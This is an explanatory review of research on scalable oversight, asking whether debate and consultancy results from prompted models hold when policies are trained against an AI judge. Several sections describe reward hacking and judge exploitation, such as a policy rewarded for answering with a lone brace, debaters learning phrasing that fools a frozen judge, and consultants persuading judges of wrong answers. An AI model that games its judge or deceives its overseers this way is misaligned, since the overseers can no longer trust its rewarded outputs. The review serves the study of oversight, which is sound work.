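# Do oversight results from prompted models hold when models are trained against the judge?

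## What a prompted test measures and what training changes

AI oversight means checking an AI system's outputs and correcting the system when they are wrong or harmful. For language models, much of the correcting happens in training, when a person or another model grades the outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what earned good grades. Researchers call the grader the judge. They call the model being graded the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

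Many studies of oversight are inference-only, meaning that no model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) change in response to the judge. The researchers prompt a model, the policy, to answer a question or argue for an answer, then show the result to a judge. They measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the ground truth, which is the correct label that they know and hide from both judge and policy. In real use, the verdict would often serve as a reward, and the policy would train against the judge, meaning that its weights would change so that the judge rates its outputs more highly. A result from a prompted test may or may not hold after this training.

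### Why the judge is often weaker than the policy

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. A person who cannot solve a problem may also miss the flaw in a polished wrong solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate between capable systems among the techniques that might let less capable overseers control more capable systems, but cautions that debate might not scale to superhuman systems.

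Developers can also end up using weak judges for ordinary reasons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for a developer to grade the next model with the previous one. Cost also favors weaker judges, because training needs a grade for every output. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) put the cost of grading a thousand answers to medical questions at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, under the grading protocols they used for each. At those rates, grading 96,000 outputs would cost about $12,800 with Opus and about $43 with Gemma.

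Training on a judge's verdicts remains the predominant approach for tasks whose outputs no program can check, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using more elaborate oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. The evidence on training with debate therefore comes from experiments.

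### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer before a judge, without an opponent. In debate, two models argue against each other, and each earns a reward for winning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models in place of human judges. In their main version of consultancy, they assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, to imitate a worst case in which human feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In an "open" version, the consultant chose which answer to argue for.

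*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train AI agents. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by self-play, improving by playing against themselves. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, an agent that lies should lose to an opponent trained to expose it, and answering honestly should become the winning strategy.

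Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a master's opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Similarly, a debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and the judge has to assess only the end of that line. The researchers support this with a theorem about a judge limited to polynomial-time computation, roughly the computations that stay manageable as a problem grows. Such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by judging answers directly. With a debate of polynomial length and optimal play, it can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains NP and is believed to be much larger. It covers whatever a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took.

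The condition of optimal play matters for prompted tests because a prompted debater has had no practice against this judge or this opponent. It may miss the decisive objection that a trained critic would find, or the rhetorical trick that a trained persuader would find, so a prompted debate could understate or overstate how well the trained game works. Kenton and colleagues (2024) state that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters that have converged in training, and they treat judge accuracy in the inference-only setting as a proxy for a protocol's value as a training signal.

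Under the 2018 proposal, users don't need to run the debate after training and can simply take the agent's opening answer. The measure that matters then is proposer accuracy, the share of the policy's own answers that are correct. It is easy to track in proposer-critic debate, used in many recent experiments, where one model gives an answer and the other criticises it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies such debates, names proposer accuracy as the final metric it cares about. The metric has no meaning when experimenters assign the sides, as in the main 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, because the debaters do not choose what they defend.

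### How a verdict becomes a reward

The oldest of the devices in use is the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on video games and simulated robots from human opinion alone, but a person could not watch thousands of hours of play. So they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. The network gives each clip a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B comes out as

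e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A one-point lead in predicted score corresponds to an option being preferred about 73% of the time. The policy is then trained to maximise the predicted score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the language-model version in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings.

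Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the fitted network with an AI judge, a language model that reads the output and gives a verdict. Researchers still have to convert the verdict into a number. In the 2026 debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times; if six votes go to the model that proposed the answer, that model receives 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25. Liu and colleagues have the judge score each output from 0 to 9 and use the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Plesner and colleagues ask the judge whether the output meets each item of a rubric and add up the weights of the items it says are met.

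For tasks such as mathematics, an automatic check of the final answer can replace the judge. Training on this check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Studies of judges use RLVR as an upper reference for roughly how much the policy could learn if the reward were always right.

Training then updates the policy, and a widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes the calculation. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

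If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the judge accepts four, the advantages are 1 and −1. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The advantages depend only on the scores, not on why the judge accepted an answer, so a correct proof and a successful bluff with the same score in the same group are reinforced equally.

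Developers can limit how far training moves a policy's distribution of outputs from its starting point by penalizing KL divergence, which measures that change. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because they saw no benefit from it, and Plesner and colleagues also trained with no effective penalty. In both studies, training for reward could therefore change the policy without this limit.

### One judge, two accuracies

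The same judge can be more accurate on some outputs than on others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the probability that a reward model ranks two outputs in the same order as the ground truth, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. During training the judge scores only outputs from the current policy, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs can be misleading.

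When a judge only accepts or rejects outputs, its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each kind of output, weighted by how common that kind is. Training a model against a frozen judge changes how common each kind is but leaves the judge's accuracy on each kind roughly unchanged.

An example with invented figures shows how large that effect can be. A judge assesses 95% of ordinary outputs correctly, but it accepts one kind of wrong output 80% of the time, so it assesses only 20% of those correctly. If that kind makes up a share *p* of all outputs, judge accuracy is 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.20*p*, or 0.95 − 0.75*p*. In this example, *p* is 0.5% before training and 90% after. The other rows of the table also require assuming that half of the ordinary outputs are correct and that the judge errs equally often on correct and incorrect ones.

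| Hypothetical case | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs with the flaw | 0.5% | 90% |
| Judge accuracy | 94.6% | 27.5% |
| Share of outputs the judge accepts | 50.2% | 77% |
| Proposer accuracy | 49.8% | 5% |

The judge is the same in both columns. Training favors a shift toward flawed outputs because the judge accepts them 80% of the time and ordinary ones only half the time. A prompted test would probably not reveal this problem. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each task in 2024, and with one output per question, a sample of that size would contain no flawed outputs slightly more than half the time.

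Real judges can be this lopsided. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a small model built to check mathematical answers against a reference. Its measured accuracy was 0.979, yet it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy they planned to train fell into any of the 14 families of degenerate answer they were watching for.

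The judge's false-positive rate is how often it accepts a wrong output, and the starting policy's propensity is how often it produces a given kind of output. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two to get the exposure, which is how often a flaw in the judge would earn a reward at the start of training. In the hypothetical case, the exposure is 0.005 × 0.80, or 0.4% of outputs. A training step in their experiments covers 256 outputs, so the judge would reward about one flawed output per step. Each reward makes such outputs a little more common in later steps, which brings more rewards.

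The last two rows of the table show reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. Judge exploitation is a broader term for any policy that wins verdicts through the judge's errors, whether or not its final answers get worse. For example, Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent debate experiment in which the proposer's answers improved while the critic swayed the judge with spurious objections. For their own 2026 runs, they define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient between verdicts and truth, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy can be misleading here, since a judge that accepts every answer scores 90% when 90% of the answers are correct. But a falling coefficient is strictly a sign of judge exploitation, and proposer accuracy must be checked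 separately to see whether the answers got worse.

A judge can be updated during training instead of frozen. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons while the policy trained, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their reward model was updated on the policy's new behaviour, unlike a judge that is tested once and then frozen.

### Three kinds of inference-only experiment

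Researchers who train debaters sort inference-only experiments into three kinds, according to how much of the training process each one imitates.

A prompted test runs the oversight protocol on a set of questions and compares the judge's verdicts with the ground truth. This measures how well the protocol works before training. If the experimenter also checks whether correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones, the test can hint at which way training will push the model at first.

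Selection experiments draw many outputs and favour those the judge scores highly. The usual form is best-of-n, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *n* applies more optimization pressure, a general term for how hard selection or training pushes outputs towards the judge's approval. Selection cannot keep an output that the model never produced. In the hypothetical case, where 0.5% of outputs have the flaw, ten draws include a flawed output about 5% of the time, so best-of-10 can raise the flaw's share to about 5% at most, and best-of-100 to about 39%. Training can go much further because each step samples from a policy that the previous steps have already shifted. Arcadia Alignment adds that selection works on each question separately, so it cannot show whether a trick learned on one question would spread to others.

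The remaining approach imitates optimization through the prompt. The experimenter might show the model its earlier attempts with their scores and ask it to do better, or search for instructions that raise its win rate. This can elicit behaviour that plain sampling would rarely produce. But the model is then reasoning about how to persuade the judge rather than being changed by thousands of small weight updates, and it may well find different tricks.

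### What a test could predict

A claim that prompted tests "predict" training can mean at least four things, and a test may succeed at one while failing at another.

On the strictest reading, a result holds only if a judge that is right, say, 90% of the time in the test is still right about 90% of the time when training ends. The hypothetical case shows that accuracy can fall far below the test score even if the judge doesn't change.

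Even if every score fell after training, the ranking could hold. Debate could still beat consultancy, or one judge could still train better policies than another, and that is often all a developer needs to know. But the ranking is not guaranteed to hold. Plesner and colleagues measured how well candidate judges agreed with stronger reference models on a fixed set of outputs, then trained policies with those judges. Agreement helped identify very weak judges but did not reliably identify the best one. On one set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did, but a policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

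This may be partly because accuracy doesn't capture everything that matters for training. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Policies differ in their likely outputs, so a reward model that works well for training one can work poorly for another, and no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for all policies.

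One can also use a test to predict the kind of failure, such as a critic that objects to everything or a policy that answers with a brace. This requires a list of the judge's errors and some idea of which ones the policy will happen to find, but not an accurate forecast of any score.

The last of the four is timing, or how many training steps pass before the failure sets in. Timing matters a lot in practice because, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out, a developer without ground-truth labels cannot easily measure accuracy during a run and keep the best version of the model. If the answers improve for a while and then get worse, the developer cannot tell from the reward alone when to stop.

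## Debate between prompted models

The first studies of debate between language models relied mainly on one reading test, QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters can read the text, but the judge cannot and has to depend on what they say and quote. This arrangement, called information asymmetry, stands in for the gap between an expert system and its overseer.

### A judge who cannot read the story

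Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters to see how debate works with skilled players. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. They debated questions about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Most readers given only 45 seconds with the story answered these questions wrong, while readers with unlimited time answered them correctly. For each question, the debaters defended the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or took a small penalty to continue.

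When human experts argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. When the consultant defended a wrong answer, judges were still right 60% of the time with human consultants and 87% of the time with GPT-4. They were right less often (74%) when GPT-4 defended the right answer. Consultancy can therefore look safe in a test with prompted models because the consultant is not yet good at deceiving judges.

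Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. More skilled consultants should be better at hiding evidence and more skilled debaters should overlook less of it, which suggests that debate would improve with skill while consultancy would get worse. But Michael and colleagues caution that skill would also help the dishonest debater, and that there may be a winning dishonest strategy that their debaters never found. They thought settling this would require more optimization pressure on the debaters.

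### Making debaters more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied some of that pressure without training. It kept the hidden story but used language models as debaters. One method, best-of-n selection, used GPT-4-Turbo to predict which argument the judge would prefer. In the other, critique-and-refinement, a model wrote critiques of a draft and the debater revised the draft using the most helpful one. Neither method used the correct answers.

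With GPT-4-Turbo debaters and best-of-16 sampling, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Language-model judges answered 76%, 54% and 48% correctly in the same conditions.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system chess players use to turn results into a skill score. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

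1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

so a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. Twenty debaters, built from four language models with varying amounts of selection and revision, competed in a tournament. Each also received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive on the right side, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. Consultancy showed the opposite trend. The more often consultants won, the less accurate the judge became.

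Some of this contrast comes from how the two protocols work. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge with probability *a* when assigned the right answer and *b* when assigned the wrong one. With each assignment used half the time, judge accuracy is

½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

A consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so one that always wins leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. In a debate between two copies of a model, one copy must lose, so extra persuasiveness changes accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other. In the experiment, it helped the honest side in debate and the dishonest side in consultancy.

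There are several reasons to doubt that training would have the same effect. The choice of language model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else, so the trend partly reflects differences between strong and weak models. Within a model, best-of-n raised both persuasiveness and judge accuracy, but for GPT-4-Turbo the gain in persuasiveness levelled off after 16 samples. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Some of the honest side's advantage may come from these concessions, which training to win could remove.

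The certified quotes also mattered a great deal. Judge accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotation tool and left only arguments, and it was higher with quotes alone than with both, so on this task the prose around the evidence helped the dishonest side. Judges also favoured longer arguments, so the researchers discarded any argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words. A developer can keep a fix like that during training, but it only covers a bias someone has already noticed.

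### When the judge can see everything

In a QuALITY debate, the judge can benefit just from learning what the story contains. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could read the article. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Five of these were text tasks in subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one used questions with images. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

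Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it compared less favorably with having the judge answer alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though no judge did as well with a debate as with the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate without it. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small or absent for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the two judges that best represent a weaker overseer.

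Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on who chooses the answer to argue for. On the hidden-article questions, the judge was more accurate with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses, than with open debate, in which one debater chooses and the other must oppose that choice. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of these questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. The judge was about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. Judge accuracy can still be high in this setup, because a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 88% of the hidden-article questions.

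A judge that accepts the consultant's wrong answers along with its correct ones would reinforce both if its verdicts were used as rewards. Judges in open debate were slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right, but much better at noticing when it was wrong.

More persuasive debaters helped judges less than they had on QuALITY. Judge accuracy rose with debaters' Elo ratings on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, but less clearly on other tasks. Best-of-4 selection seemed to raise a debater's rating without substantially affecting judge accuracy, and cutting debates from three rounds to one did not change the results significantly. Kenton and colleagues had intended best-of-n as a proxy for training, and they called the lack of improvement "a mildly negative sign for debate as a training protocol". They also warned that their findings applied only to inference-only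 debate and that a proper test with training might give different results.

Their transcripts show that debate can fail when the judge cannot follow a correct objection. In 11 of the 12 logic-task debates examined that the strongest judge got wrong, the error came from the judge's own faulty logic, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. These experiments use free-form debate, in which the debaters write ordinary prose and the judge weighs the whole transcript, whereas the 2018 proposal has the judge assess only the end of one line of argument. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

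Results have not become more consistent with newer models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reported debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. The share of human judges choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

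### Wider gaps between judge and debater

A judge that can oversee today's models may be too weak for later ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as models become more capable relative to their overseers. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, had many models play both roles, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

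In the debate game, the judge was the overseer. More capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed about the same regardless of capability. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat, because two evenly matched debaters argue against each other, and they considered the result promising. It suggests that making the judge stronger helps oversight more than making the debaters stronger hurts it.

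They then used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Elo points above the overseer. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each model, once checked, helps oversee a slightly stronger one.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
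| Preventing a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

The figures for debate and the other games are not directly comparable, although debate appears to be far ahead. A debate judge who flips a coin succeeds half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. A debate figure of 51.7% would be barely better than chance. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

These are extrapolations from prompted models. Engels and colleagues note that fine-tuning models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not do this across the models they tested because many are proprietary. The debaters' ratings may therefore be flat partly because nobody had trained them to mislead this judge.

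### When a critic helps

Debate helps some judges and not others, so a developer would want to know in advance which case applies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose a condition for when debate helps that fits their own results. They used proposer-critic debate with nothing hidden from the judge. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic said whether it agreed, and both made two rounds of speeches before the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer, unlike the second debater in Kenton and colleagues' open debates. For comparison, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

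The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. There were five pairs of models, each with a weaker judge and a stronger debater that served as both proposer and critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 score for "incorrect", for example, combines the share of rejected solutions that are wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of about 0.38, because it never rejects a wrong solution and so scores zero for "incorrect".

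| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge checks the argument: consultancy | Judge checks the argument: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
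| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in the reviewed transcripts where its verdict was right. With a simpler judge prompt, consultancy improved and the larger Qwen pair's gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this lower figure as more reliable, so the overall range of gains is about 7 to 16 points.

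A judge can raise its macro-F1 merely by rejecting more often. In the example above, a judge that flips a coin would score about 0.49, higher than one that accepts everything, although neither has learned anything about the solutions. This doesn't seem to explain the gains in the three pairs that improved, because their false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

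This kind of improvement is useful for training. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Rejecting a correct answer can still do some harm, though, because GRPO can make that answer less likely.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic gave the judge a "usable advantage". For this, the critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

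Neither part held for the two pairs that did not gain from debate. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Both judges also did less checking when a critic was present. Being better at verifying solutions than at producing them did not predict which pairs gained, because this was true of every debater, including those in the pairs where debate made no difference.

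Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two parts of the condition also failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. Each judge came from the same model family as its debater, so the experiment does not test whether the pattern would hold across families.

For the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 in debate came within 3 points of the critic's. That works well when the critic is trying to be accurate, as it was here. It mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and rarely invented objections. A critic trained only to defeat the proposer would be rewarded for any false objection the judge accepted, and the judge's closeness to the critic could then be a disadvantage.

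Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening speech. In the successful pairs, the verdict stayed the same 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not change significantly. Similarly, in earlier studies, Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect from extra rounds, and Khan and colleagues' language-model judges did best after one or two. But Elasky and colleagues limit their claim to judging at test time, because later speeches might still be useful in training.

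### What the prompted studies predict

Read as forecasts of what would happen under training, these results support four predictions.

1. Debate will beat consultancy. A policy trained through debate should end with higher proposer accuracy than one trained through consultancy, and its judge should be more accurate. The fairest comparison is with open consultancy, since a policy in ordinary use chooses its own answers. If debate improves the verdicts but leaves the policy's answers no better, the prediction holds only for the judge.

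2. More persuasive debaters will help the judge. As training makes debaters better at winning, judge accuracy should rise. The evidence is strongest where debaters can quote a hidden text and weaker elsewhere. A run in which debaters beat their earlier versions while judge accuracy falls would contradict it.

3. One critique will be enough. Training with a single critique should work about as well as training with several rounds. This could fail if critics learn to make false objections, because the proposer would then need a chance to answer them. Prompted critics seldom made such objections, so the tests gave rebuttals little to correct.

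4. The critic must outperform the judge. Debate should help only while the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims. Both can change during a run, so a test before training covers only the starting point. The prediction would be wrong if debate training worked with a critic no better than the judge, and incomplete if training failed even though both conditions continued to hold.

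## Training debaters on the same reading task

In 2023 and 2024, two groups trained language models to debate on QuALITY, the reading test used in the first studies of prompted models, in which the judge can't see the story. Because the task is the same, their results allow the closest comparison between prompted and trained debaters.

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic, 2023

The AI company Anthropic made the first attempt. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of its Claude 2 model as debater and judge. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's, because models in Anthropic's earlier work had failed to engage with their opponents and had not been coherent enough for several rounds.

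One model wrote the speeches for both answers, and the judge read both. The reward for each speech was the judge's log-odds for the answer it supported. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80%, the speech for A got a reward of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the speech for B got about −1.4.

In early runs, the judge did not change during training. The debater learned to open its case for the wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance, then claiming that a closer look supported its own side. The judge rewarded this phrasing whatever the story said. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and the problem went away.

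On 500 other questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, which had the same training but saw no speeches, stayed at about 67%. But each figure averages over weak and strong debaters, so the rise shows the benefit of training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' Elo ratings, even though training had made the debaters more persuasive.

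He suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough. It is also possible that speeches for wrong answers improved about as much as speeches for right ones, which would leave accuracy unchanged when a debater faces its own copy. A small effect would also have been easy to miss, because the sampling error on 500 questions is about 2 percentage points at this level of accuracy.

### A judge with calibrated confidence

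Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, first and then froze it, so that any later change in accuracy could only come from the debaters. Without this training, the judge's stated probabilities were overconfident, and in consultancy it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

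To correct this, they fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They trained it to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence rather than the correct answers. The judge became more accurate and better calibrated (its probabilities came closer to how often it was right).

Calibration mattered for training because the judge's confidence would serve as the reward. If that confidence is always near 0% or 100%, it barely distinguishes a slightly better speech from a much better one. Calibration also made the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer, since a judge that tends to side with whoever is speaking will do badly in consultancy for reasons unrelated to debate.

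### Training on pairs of speeches

The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It was far less capable than its judge but, unlike the judge, could read the story. It first went through supervised fine-tuning, learning to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo.

Arnesen and colleagues then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of outputs without fitting a separate reward model. In this case, a pair was two speeches, A and B, defending the same answer at the same point in a debate. DPO gives each speech *y* an implied score

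*s*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)),

where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the policy now gives the speech and *π*₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before DPO. A speech scores highly if training has made it more likely. The scores of A and B give a probability of preferring A, by the same formula that reward models use. Training adjusts the policy to bring this probability closer to the judge's preference.

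Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech was better, and Lambert notes that it gives every pair equal weight. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's confidence in the debater's answer was *c*(A) after one speech and *c*(B) after the other, the target probability was

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*c*(A) − *c*(B)))).

Confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of about 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give about 52%, so the policy learns little from a near tie. In a trial round, debaters trained this way won more often than those trained with standard DPO.

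The constant *β* controls how far the policy has to move to reach a target. Arnesen and colleagues set it to 0.5. At that value, the policy reaches an 80% target once DPO has multiplied the ratio of the better speech's probability to the worse one's by 16. With *β* at 0.1, DPO would have to multiply that ratio by about a million.

The pairs came from self-play. In each debate, one side wrote two alternative speeches on each of its two turns, and the debate continued separately from each. This produced four transcripts and three pairs. The reward for a closing speech was the judge's confidence at the end of its transcript, and the reward for an opening speech was the average over the two transcripts that followed from it. Neither reward depended on the correct answer. Covering both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs. After training on them, the researchers collected a second batch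 of the same size from the improved model, then went back to the fine-tuned model and trained it on both batches.

### Better debaters, slightly better verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues tested the debater at several stages of the final training run, using 433 questions. In a tournament between these versions, the win rate rose from 31% for the model with only supervised fine-tuning to 67% for the fully trained one, a gain of about 260 Elo points. When each version debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher for the fully trained model, or about 17 more correct verdicts. More skilled debaters improved judge accuracy on both easy and hard questions. A question counted as easy if the fine-tuned debater picked the right answer when it could choose a side.

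Consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. It agreed with the consultant 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time afterwards. Flat accuracy means that training helped consultants about equally whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the judge accepted about 54% of right answers before training and 68% afterwards, while its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, nearly doubled from about 18% to 32%.

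The two kinds of training also affected quoting differently. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before DPO. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first.

Arnesen and colleagues also used an unmodified GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, to judge the same models. Win rates under this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that debaters learned to make arguments that persuade judges in general, while consultants partly learned the quirks of one judge. Both correlations were calculated from a small number of versions of each model.

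### What the opponent adds

Debate could beat consultancy just because the judge reads both sides, even if the debaters' replies to each other didn't help. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with two stronger forms of consultancy. They used the same trained consultant in every form and changed only what the judge read.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
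| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

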